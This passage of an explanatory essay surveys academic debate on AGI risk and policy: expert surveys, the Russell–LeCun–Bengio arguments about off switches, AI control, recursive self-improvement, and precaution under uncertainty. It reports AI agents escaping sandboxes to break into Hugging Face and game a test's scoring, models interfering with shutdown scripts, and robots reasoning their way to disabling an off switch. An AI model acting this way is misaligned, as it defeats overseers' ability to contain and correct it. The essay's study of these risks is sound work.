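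The study provides very little information about university computer scientists. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, in unspecified fields, and all of them had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. Some people may also have felt pressure to give a higher number after listening to the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous.

People who know the subject well also disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, in which the interviewer met more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. Familiarity and concern are most likely linked both because some newcomers become worried when they hear the arguments and because people who are already worried go on to learn more. None of these studies can show how much each cause contributes.

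### What scientists think about being governed

Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, looked more directly at regulation. They interviewed 15 researchers and technologists before January 2021, about half in AI and half in biotechnology, whom they found through contacts and recommendations. Four-fifths of the interviewees worked in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their field. Nathan and Hyams identified four themes in the interviews: an engineering mindset, self-government, incentives, and norms.

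The engineering mindset is a strong preference for understanding and building things over arguing about rules. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not have to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". Someone like him is indifferent to state regulation rather than opposed to it, and might support it in a poll but never do anything to bring it about. Another researcher thought most people working to make AI more capable would be outright hostile to any governance of their research.

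Interviewees often described their colleagues as uninterested in policy but had detailed opinions about it themselves. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, or that the study may have attracted the few who do care. The first explanation is plausible, given how badly language researchers misjudged some of their colleagues' opinions in the 2022 survey.

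Several interviewees thought self-government was unavoidable because only the people at the cutting edge understand the technology well enough to make rules for it. An AI researcher said it was the only kind of governance happening in AI. A biologist complained that his field could not get anyone else to govern it. Another AI expert saw the risk of putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". People with these views could accept state regulation if experts helped write the details. They showed much less interest in giving the public a say, and hardly anyone raised the idea unprompted.

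Interviewees mostly thought that incentives in universities already worked quite well, since academics who break the rules lose their funding. When Nathan and Hyams pressed a senior academic who also worked in the private sector on how to make AI safer, he hesitated and then suggested regulating big technology companies. This fits the strong support for regulation in the polls of professors, but it suggests that some academics mainly want rules for others. One interviewee described people with technical skills leaving Washington for higher salaries in California, which would deprive the government of the expertise it needs to regulate well.

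The norms theme covers moral persuasion, academic fashion and the boundaries between research communities. A senior AI researcher said only a "small minority" took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously, and several interviewees described AI safety as separate from the rest of the field. Some expected a prominent disaster to change the culture quickly. If they were right, an accident could raise support for government action much faster than arguments would.

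Nathan and Hyams also noticed that people tended to worry about fields next to their own. One interviewee who knew the safeguards on DNA synthesis was amazed that protein designers had nothing similar. This is a problem for governance because researchers can change a technology most easily when they start building it, and it may be too entrenched to change by the time outsiders can see the harm.

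Only 28 of the 97 researchers interviewed in 2022 discussed policy. Eleven of them said policymakers don't know enough about AI. Six said regulation was needed, six wanted AGI regulated, and five wanted regulation that would not slow down research. Some people are counted more than once. Doubts about policymakers could be as good a reason for governments to hire people who understand AI as to leave it alone.

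### Small samples, committed interviewers and old answers

Ninety-seven interviews are enough to find the main objections, but too few to compare groups within the field. For example, 57 per cent of the 19 computer vision researchers never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30 per cent of the 19 who worked on reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. The difference makes sense, because reinforcement learning researchers often see systems exploit badly specified goals, but it amounts to about five people.

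*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* presents a first batch of 11 transcripts, five of them from people chosen because their opinions about safety seemed particularly useful. Anyone who read only that batch would overestimate how much AI researchers think about safety.

The interviewers were not neutral. Gates told an audience at Stanford that AGI would probably arrive within our lifetimes and that safety research needed much more investment. When interviewees said people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates often replied that the AI might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. Arguing back is a good way to test how firmly someone holds a view, but some interviewees may have agreed out of politeness. Gates tended not to ask sceptics whether they would work on alignment, to avoid frustrating them. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and no one else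 systematically checked the work.

Some of the reasons have dated more than others. In 2022, "I can't see AGI coming from current progress" was a judgement about systems such as GPT-3. AI systems have since reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Interviewees who wanted to see examples of lost control in existing systems could now point to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, although that was not a case of AI resisting shutdown. The objection that people have conflicting goals too does not depend on how capable AI is, so researchers could still make it today.

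## Academic arguments over whether AGI risk is plausible and near

Most of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 had given AGI risk little thought, but several well-known academics have argued about it in public for years. Two of the most prominent on the worried side are Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio. Besides his professorship in Montreal, Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop safer AI. Their argument has four steps:

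1. It is possible to build AGI.
2. A capable system with a wrongly specified goal has reason to resist correction.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to prevent this.
4. AGI may arrive before anybody finds one.

A researcher can find every step fairly plausible and still think the outcome unlikely. If she gives each of the four steps a 50 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 6 per cent. That is close to the median answers on extinction in the AI Impacts surveys. To reach 50 per cent overall, she would have to give each step about 84 per cent.

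In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that even if somebody learned to control AGI, the world would still lack institutions to stop a company or government from using it to seize power.

### Whether it is possible to build AGI

Yann LeCun, probably the best-known academic sceptic, accepts this step. He is a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company he started after leaving Meta, where he was a chief AI scientist. He told the Google executive James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he has no doubt machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in all domains.

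He objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is specialised, which is why a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess, and that no system can be good at everything. This is mostly a point about vocabulary. Bengio uses AGI to mean AI that is at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, and such a system could be dangerous whatever people call it.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers keep mistaking success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. They also describe programs with words like "understand", which make the programs sound more capable than they are. She doubts that intelligence is a quantity that can simply be increased in a machine. In her view, human thinking depends on having a body, on emotions, and on common sense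 that people acquire as small children and can hardly put into words, so a machine could pass exams and still be unable to handle everyday situations.

Bengio replies that such objections confuse how a system works with what it can do. He agrees that AI does not think the way people do, but says the danger depends on its capabilities and goals. He also thinks AGI and its risks may not require consciousness.

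Recent test results mostly support Bengio. ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, measures something close to the flexible reasoning that Mitchell thought machines lacked. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions. Anyone who argued in 2021 that this general type of AI would never cope with unfamiliar puzzles was wrong. Mitchell's warning against reading too much into one test still holds, because solving puzzles on a screen doesn't require a body or interaction with other people.

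Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do soon.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer, is unconvinced. He is an emeritus professor at Berkeley and now works full-time at Inria, France's national computing institute. In an interview with the newspaper Libération, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. He criticises Geoffrey Hinton in particular for believing that scientists have figured out how the brain works and can copy it in silicon, and that superintelligence will follow once the copies pool what they learn. Jordan finds none of these claims credible. But Bengio's argument requires only that a system can do what human experts do, by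 whatever method, so it doesn't depend on a theory of the brain.

### A robot that fetches coffee

Russell's standard example of a wrongly specified goal is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. In Scientific American he argues that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, for the same reason as the imaginary chief executive in Gates's interviews.

Russell gave a more mathematical version in a 2019 online argument with LeCun and others, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Suppose the robot gets one point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It can expect 0.99 points if it leaves that person alone and 1 point if it can stop them without losing any points, so stopping them is the best plan. The designers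 also wanted to be able to change their minds, but they left that out of the robot's objective.

The obvious fix is to subtract points for hurting people. The last column of the table shows the results of a 100-point penalty.

| What the robot does | Expected points, coffee only | Expected points, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Knocks the person out | 1 | −99 |
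| Locks the person out of the room | 1 | 1 |

The penalty rules out violence, but the robot still does better by locking the door than by leaving the person alone. If the designers add a penalty for locking doors, the robot might hide the switch instead. Bengio compares the problem to writing laws for companies with excellent lawyers. The rules work well when an AI can easily reach its goal within them. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to reach the goal and still comply, and it may find one that respects the letter of the rules but not their purpose.

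LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had started the 2019 argument with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. AI did not evolve that way, and they wrote that intelligence no more creates such a drive than horns do. This is a good reply to films about resentful robots, but it doesn't answer Russell, because the robot in his argument has no wish to dominate anyone.

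Zador's stronger objection is that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If interfering carries a 2 per cent chance that somebody stops the robot for good, the robot's expected score falls to 0.98, and leaving people alone becomes the better plan. Russell's result depends on interference carrying little risk. But that risk falls as systems become more capable, so Zador's objection is less reassuring about the systems that worry Russell than about weak ones.

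LeCun also argued that a coffee robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. More importantly, he thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, just as no sensible company sells cars without brakes. The first point works for errands but not for goals that are never completed, such as maximising profits.

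Russell answered the second point with an example from Facebook, where LeCun then worked. LeCun had said that Facebook no longer chose what to show people by maximising clicks. Russell replied that clicks must have been the wrong objective, yet clever people had built it into a system that reached billions. Both men had a point. Facebook did deploy a bad objective, but its engineers were able to correct it because the software did nothing to stop them.

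### The agents that got out in July 2026

LeCun said in a 2019 comment that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent systems, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. That claim is out of date because companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and such agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI thought it had isolated them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

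LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about these incidents. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Jordan likewise blames bad engineering. He told Libération that OpenAI had let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them, whereas chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get.

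This explanation is probably right about the cause, but it helps the sceptics less than it seems to. Russell's complaint is that AI does what people ask for instead of what they want. If METR is right about the motive, the agents broke into another company because it was useful for a task, not because anyone had made them want to commit crimes. The coffee example follows the same pattern.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI resists correction, since the agents were not trying to avoid shutdown. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research looked for such resistance directly in staged tests and found that some models interfered with a shutdown script, even when told to allow shutdown. Such tests do not show whether a model would do the same outside an artificial setting, or whether it was protecting itself or just finishing its work.

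Russell goes further in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, where he says that observation and some measurement show AI systems to have a very strong self-preservation instinct. The staged tests cannot support a claim that strong. His argument is better without it, because the coffee robot doesn't need an instinct to have a reason to interfere with its off switch.

### Whether anybody can prevent it

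Bengio's main claim is that nobody knows how to make AGI behave morally, or even as its developers intend. He writes that critics can't offer a method that demonstrably controls even current advanced systems.

LeCun thinks AI will be easier to control than people fear. He argued in 2019 that parents and lawmakers have corrected bad behaviour for thousands of years even though they can influence people only from outside, while engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. If a dangerous system escaped control anyway, he said, people could build a second AI to neutralise it, and with similar computing power the specialised system would always beat the general one.

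Bengio pointed out a technical difficulty with using one AI to supervise another. A program trained to judge behaviour makes mistakes, and a second program trained to get good ratings from it tends to find and exploit them. He didn't claim that this problem was insoluble, but he suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving it and that Russell would not. If failure killed everyone, the remaining 0.1 per cent would mean about eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Part of their disagreement may therefore be about how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment on AI can settle.

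As a remedy, Russell has proposed building machines that are unsure what people want. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a model in which a robot announces its plan and gives a person the chance to switch it off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan would gain the person 10 points and a 40 per cent chance that it would lose them 10. Going ahead without asking is worth 2 points on average (6 minus 4). If the person knows whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one, letting them decide is worth 6, because the losses disappear. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by asking, and any chance that the person might stop it by mistake would be a reason to disable the switch.

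The idea is elegant, but it relies on people knowing what they want and on the machine's estimates of its own uncertainty being accurate. Companies do not build today's chatbots this way. Russell told Estonia's public broadcaster, in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, that developers train them to please users, even at the expense of the truth. He also said that a reliable off switch for AI agents would need a cryptographic stop code that the system could not crack, alter or delete when copying itself. He considers this difficult but essential.

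Events in 2026 support the claim that reliable control does not exist yet. In 2019 LeCun expected competent designers to include safeguards, but in 2026 he described the safeguards at one of the world's leading AI companies as horribly designed. Conitzer says that over the past two years leading models have failed in ways he isn't sure anybody clearly anticipated. For example, models trained to reason step by step sometimes produce reasoning that leads them to act against their safety training.

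LeCun's belief that people could fix these problems has not been refuted. He calls the break-ins "totally preventable", and better sandboxes might well have stopped them. But a sandbox that holds current agents may not hold more capable ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* gives Russell's view that a superintelligent system would foresee any attempt to switch it off. He compares such an attempt to trying to beat the best Go program by just putting stones on the right squares.

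### Whether AGI is near

At a summit in India, Russell said AGI was one to four years away, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. He cited an OpenAI system that he said had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important open problems in mathematics within days.

AI's progress in mathematics may be a misleading guide to its progress in other areas. LeCun explains to Manyika that a computer can check a proof or run a program, so a system can mark its own work and learn from the result. In most other areas, a person has to judge the answer. A system could therefore become superhuman at mathematics while improving slowly at tasks such as running a school.

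Bengio avoids giving a date. In the 2019 debate, he said there were reasons to believe that machines smart enough to escape human control would not exist soon. He changed his mind because of ChatGPT. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalls knowing some of the safety arguments but not taking them seriously until he thought about whether his children and grandchild would have a life in 10 or 20 years. In his essay, he argues that progress could continue at its current rate or stall for decades, and that nobody can honestly rule out either.

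LeCun thinks companies are on the wrong path. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in a text, and he gives Manyika three reasons why this won't lead to human-level AI:

- **The physical world has too much detail.** A model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because the number of words is finite. It can't do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Scientists get around this by ignoring most details, as when they predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and LeCun wants AI to learn to do that too.
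- **Language models can't plan properly.** People can imagine an action, predict its result and choose another action if they don't like it. That requires a model of how the world works.
- **Training can't cover every question.** Developers pay experts to write good answers for models to learn from, but the supply of possible questions is endless. A system that seemed brilliant can look stupid when somebody asks something slightly different.

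The last point is the most out of date. Conitzer, who tries to get silly answers out of AI as a hobby, finds it increasingly hard with the leading models. The point about planning is also partly out of date. LeCun himself says that some systems now generate many possible answers and pick the best. He considers this a primitive kind of search and says these systems are no longer pure language models. He could be right about pure language models and still be wrong about how soon companies will reach AGI by adding to them.

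His argument about the physical world is stronger. Solving a hard mathematical problem doesn't show that an AI could find its way around a stranger's kitchen. But he is talking about full human intelligence, and a system might not need that to cause a disaster. Bengio thinks an AI that matched the best human AI researchers, who work at a computer, would be enough.

LeCun still maintains that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He said so at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech trade fair he called the industry's faith in scaling up these models "a bit of a delusion", but conceded that they are already superhuman at translation and some coding.

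He also has money at stake, since his company, AMI Labs, raised more than $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models (Brown University, 2026). This doesn't make him wrong, and he worked on AI that learns from video long before he founded the company. Companies that sell language models have the opposite interest. AMI Labs is also trying to produce the breakthroughs that he says are missing, and if it succeeded, human-level AI could arrive sooner than his criticism of language models suggests.

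### How quickly new abilities spread

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who worked at Facebook before starting his doctorate at Princeton, doubt that even very capable AI would change the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from the later stages, in which companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations change how they work to benefit from them.

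The later stages take time. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned whole factories around electricity. Hospitals and banks have further reasons to move slowly, because mistakes there can have serious consequences and regulators oversee them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course over decades and conclude that governments should focus on making society resilient.

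Even Anthropic accepts part of this. In its 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself*, which Conitzer quotes, the company points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows.

Some technology does spread fast. LeCun remembers that practically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone used deep learning within eighteen months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition. That change required only new software in products people already had. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for work that requires new buildings, new habits or new laws.

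How much slow adoption reduces AGI risk depends on how people would lose control. Russell described two possibilities to NDTV. In the first, people gradually hand over the running of companies and governments to machines, until society can no longer manage without them. This requires widespread adoption, so it would be slow if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. In the second, a powerful system suddenly acts against people it regards as a threat. Such a system could do damage before anybody had bought it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in did not depend on Hugging Face adopting them.

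### When AI builds AI

Progress inside a laboratory could also be fast while adoption outside it stays slow, especially if AI takes over the research. In a scenario Bengio describes, a company that has trained one AI to match its best researchers can run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night. The copies would design a better AI, which would do even better research. Going from AGI to something far more capable might take only months.

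Companies report that AI already does much of their work. Anthropic stated in *When AI Builds Itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it added that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic made these measurements itself and used its own models as raters.

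AI can write a large share of a research team's code without speeding up the research by a similar amount. Suppose a team spends 30 per cent of its time writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole project takes 73 per cent as long as before, so the team is about 1.4 times as fast.

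Outside measurements have not so far shown AI accelerating its own development. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capability. The best score rose faster after April 2024 than before, but since September 2024 it has climbed at a fairly steady 14 points a year. If AI were making AI research faster and faster, the score should start to climb more quickly at some point. The steady rise doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because progress might have slowed without AI's help.

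*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that in mid-2026 AI was better at carrying out research than at judging what counts as a good answer.

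Conitzer, who does not work for a frontier lab, ran a simple test for his November 2026 paper. Using an ordinary account, he asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so without further help, then improved the model when he asked. The result was far weaker than the AI that built it, as he expected with so little computing power. He concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, which does not prove that it could invent a better successor. However, frontier labs have stronger AI and vastly more computing power, so a few good ideas might be enough.

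Outsiders otherwise have to rely largely on what people in the industry tell them. Jordan dismisses the companies' calls to slow down as a way to protect themselves while claiming to protect humanity. Russell disagrees, pointing out in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that Sam Altman warned of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed and before he had anything to gain from it. This is a better defence of Altman's early warnings than of warnings from companies now preparing to sell shares. Conitzer thinks many employees who raise the alarm are sincere, but he does not base his argument on their sincerity.

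Conitzer's paper also describes how academics' attitudes to speculation have changed. He remembers three groups at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California: people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists. A young woman sat down beside him and began by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. The academics disliked such talk, and Conitzer traces their caution to the AI winters.

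He finds the groups harder to tell apart now. Academics are still somewhat more cautious, but AI can already do so much that discussing it takes little speculation. Some tell him they are sure AI will surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but they seem to carry on with their lives as before. If he is right, an academic's silence about AGI is poor evidence that she thinks it is far away.

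In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the list was so varied because people were imagining different outcomes. If the process didn't simply fizzle out, the result might be:

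- a much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems but stays mostly within computers
- AI that acts directly in the physical world, for instance by running robot factories, but still reasons in ways people can follow
- AI whose ideas people can't understand at all, so that asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey

Better computer security might be adequate preparation for the first of these and nearly useless for the last. Conitzer doesn't know which is most likely and doubts that many people have thought hard about it. He would like that clarified before anybody starts. Some researchers hope to let AI do the safety research as well, but he calls relying on this a "Hail Mary".

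The paper ends with a game in which two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If neither starts, each gets 0.

| Damage *r* | Each player's result if both start | What each player should do |
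|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +1/2 | Start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | Start, although both would be better off if neither did |
| 3/2 | −2 | Hold off, whatever the other does |

In this model, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1 (the middle row). When *r* is above 1, starting hurts the player who does it more than it helps, so a country that believed the risk was that high would have no selfish reason to race.

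The risks from the two projects may not add together, though. If self-improving AI either always destroys humanity or never does, a second project adds no risk once the first has started. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well do so too. Under this assumption, with *r* at 3/2, each player should start if the other starts and wait if the other waits. A credible assurance that the other side will wait is then enough to keep both from starting, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side would gain by breaking its promise.

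## Academic arguments over whether AGI risk should set policy

In Conitzer's game, each player knows the damage *r*, which real governments don't know and nobody can measure. University researchers disagree about whether governments should act before the evidence is settled, and about whether concern about AGI takes attention away from people AI already harms.

### The case for acting early

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) makes one of the fullest academic cases for early action. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Most of the 25 authors are computer scientists at universities, including Stuart Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The others include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

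"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that governments should prepare now, because companies might build AI that outperforms people in many critical areas within this decade or the next, and setting up a competent regulator takes years. It points out that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change. The paper does not claim to know that AGI is coming soon, and it admits that researchers have not agreed on how extreme risks would arise or how to manage them. It still concludes that preparing too late would be far worse than wasting some money by preparing too early, because an unprepared government may not get another chance.

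They want technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By their estimate, only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. They also want governments to:

- make developers register key information about their most powerful systems and report incidents
- protect whistleblowers
- give outside auditors full access to these systems, including their inner workings, from the start of development
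- hold developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented
- make developers produce a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits.

Governments should also be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems that might escape human control, and to halt it until adequate protections exist. Small, predictable models and low-risk academic research would avoid most of the paperwork.

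A software company can normally release a product unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. The proposed safety case would be a big change because the developer of a very powerful AI system would have to show that it was safe enough, as aircraft makers already do.

Bengio and colleagues also try to avoid the disagreement about when AGI will arrive by proposing strict rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. For example, a law could require extra security for any system that can copy itself to other computers without help. If no system ever gains this ability, the law costs companies very little, so a professor who expects AGI in five years and one who expects it in fifty could both support it.

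These rules work only if someone detects the capability. The same paper warns that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so it recommends large safety margins. The rules would then also cover some harmless systems, and the professor who expects AGI in fifty years might no longer consider the rules a small burden.

### A small probability of a very large loss

The usual way to judge a precaution is to compare its cost with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose losing control of AI would do $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. Suppose also that a $50 billion programme of testing and oversight would cut the chance of this disaster by a tenth.

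If the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss without the programme is 1 per cent of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. Cutting that by a tenth saves an expected $100 billion, twice the programme's $50 billion cost. The programme is therefore worth paying for, even though there is a 99 per cent chance that the disaster would not have happened without it.

The programme breaks even when the chance of disaster is 0.5 per cent, and experts disagree about whether the real chance is higher or lower. The table uses extinction estimates from AI experts and superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' 2022 forecasting tournament. The middle half of each group's answers fall between the lower and upper quartiles.

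| Whose estimate | Chance of disaster | Expected saving | Worth $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | $1,200 billion | Yes |
| AI experts, median | 3% | $300 billion | Yes |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | $100 billion | Yes |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | $38 billion | No |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | $25 billion | No |

AI experts and superforecasters had spent months trying to persuade each other, but the typical AI expert would pay for the programme and the typical superforecaster would not.

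Extinction would cost far more than a year of economic output. If the damage were ten times as large, the programme would break even at a 0.05 per cent probability of disaster and would be justified in every row of the table. The result also assumes that the programme cuts the risk by a tenth, which nobody has measured either. If the programme didn't reduce the risk at all, it would not be justified at any probability of disaster.

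### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates like these, because they find no sound method behind them.

Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar past events and no reliable theory to work from, so they have to guess. The middle half of the AI experts in the tournament put the probability between 0.25 and 12 per cent, a nearly fiftyfold range. A car insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have observed many small impacts and understand the physics well enough to calculate how often large ones occur.

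Forecasters without a method can sometimes point to a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that this doesn't work for very rare events. If two forecasters knew the true probability of everything they predicted, but one never gave an answer below 1 per cent, she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Her forecasts of events above that threshold would still be perfect, and a standard scoring method would need roughly a hundred million predictions to show with confidence that the other forecaster was better.

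They are just as critical of surveys. Averaging many guesses doesn't help if the guessers share a bias, and people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' estimates.

As Grace argues, surveys like the 2024 AI Impacts survey can show that many AI researchers take the danger of AGI seriously, even though that survey's 10 per cent median doesn't measure the risk in the way that a crash rate measures the risk of driving.

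Their argument about legitimacy is stronger and doesn't depend on statistics. They believe that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government bans companies from publishing their most capable models for anyone to download, and a small firm that relies on such a model has to close. Its owner can fairly ask why, and "experts put the risk at 3 per cent" is a poor answer if the experts can't explain how they reached that figure.

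This objection applies mainly to expensive restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A requirement to report serious incidents would probably pass that test, but a ban on training large models would not.

They also warn about treating extinction as an almost infinite loss. Somebody who counts all the people who might ever live can justify nearly any measure against nearly any risk above zero. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs anything they give up by believing. The comparison is fair for someone who reasons that way, but the calculation above justified the programme at a risk of 1 per cent without assuming an infinite loss.

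A reader commented below the essay that uncertainty also weakens arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is also a prediction about something that has never happened. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that a policy would raise it.

The best argument against restrictions based on AGI risk is that the burden of proof should be on those who want to restrict other people. That is a reasonable moral rule, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. Following it does little harm if a mistake can be corrected but a great deal if the mistake is irreversible, which is the kind Bengio and colleagues are worried about.

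Policymakers may also be able to plan without agreeing on a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that empirical evidence on catastrophic risk is scarce and that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but points out that analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty. For example, an official who can't put a number on the risk might still know whether she is confident that it is below 0.5 per cent, the level at which the imaginary programme breaks even. If she isn't, that is an argument for the programme.

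In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes estimating the cost of the most severe AI risks, as the American government already requires insurers to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would give officials a better idea of the damage, but they would still have to guess how likely it is.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly and that resilience should be the main protection against catastrophe. They want governments to make society better at withstanding damage instead of restricting who may build powerful AI.

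To stop a terrorist group from using AI to design a virus, a policy of restriction would try to keep the group from getting capable models. A policy of resilience would include checking orders placed with DNA suppliers, testing sewage for new diseases and keeping vaccine factories ready. These precautions would help no matter who designed the virus, and even if it had evolved naturally. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of AI. Everyone would then depend on the same systems, and a single flaw could affect everyone.

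*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* restated this position after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It rejected the popular theory that such warnings are a marketing trick and called them sincere, wrong and bad for AI safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in this essay that it is reasonable to believe governments spend drastically too little on protecting society from AI risks, even leaving superintelligence aside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has claimed that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Narayanan and Kapoor find his wording somewhat exaggerated but don't think the idea is obviously impossible, and they want security researchers to study it. About five years earlier, Narayanan had told his Princeton students that cascading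 failures could disable most of the internet for a long time.

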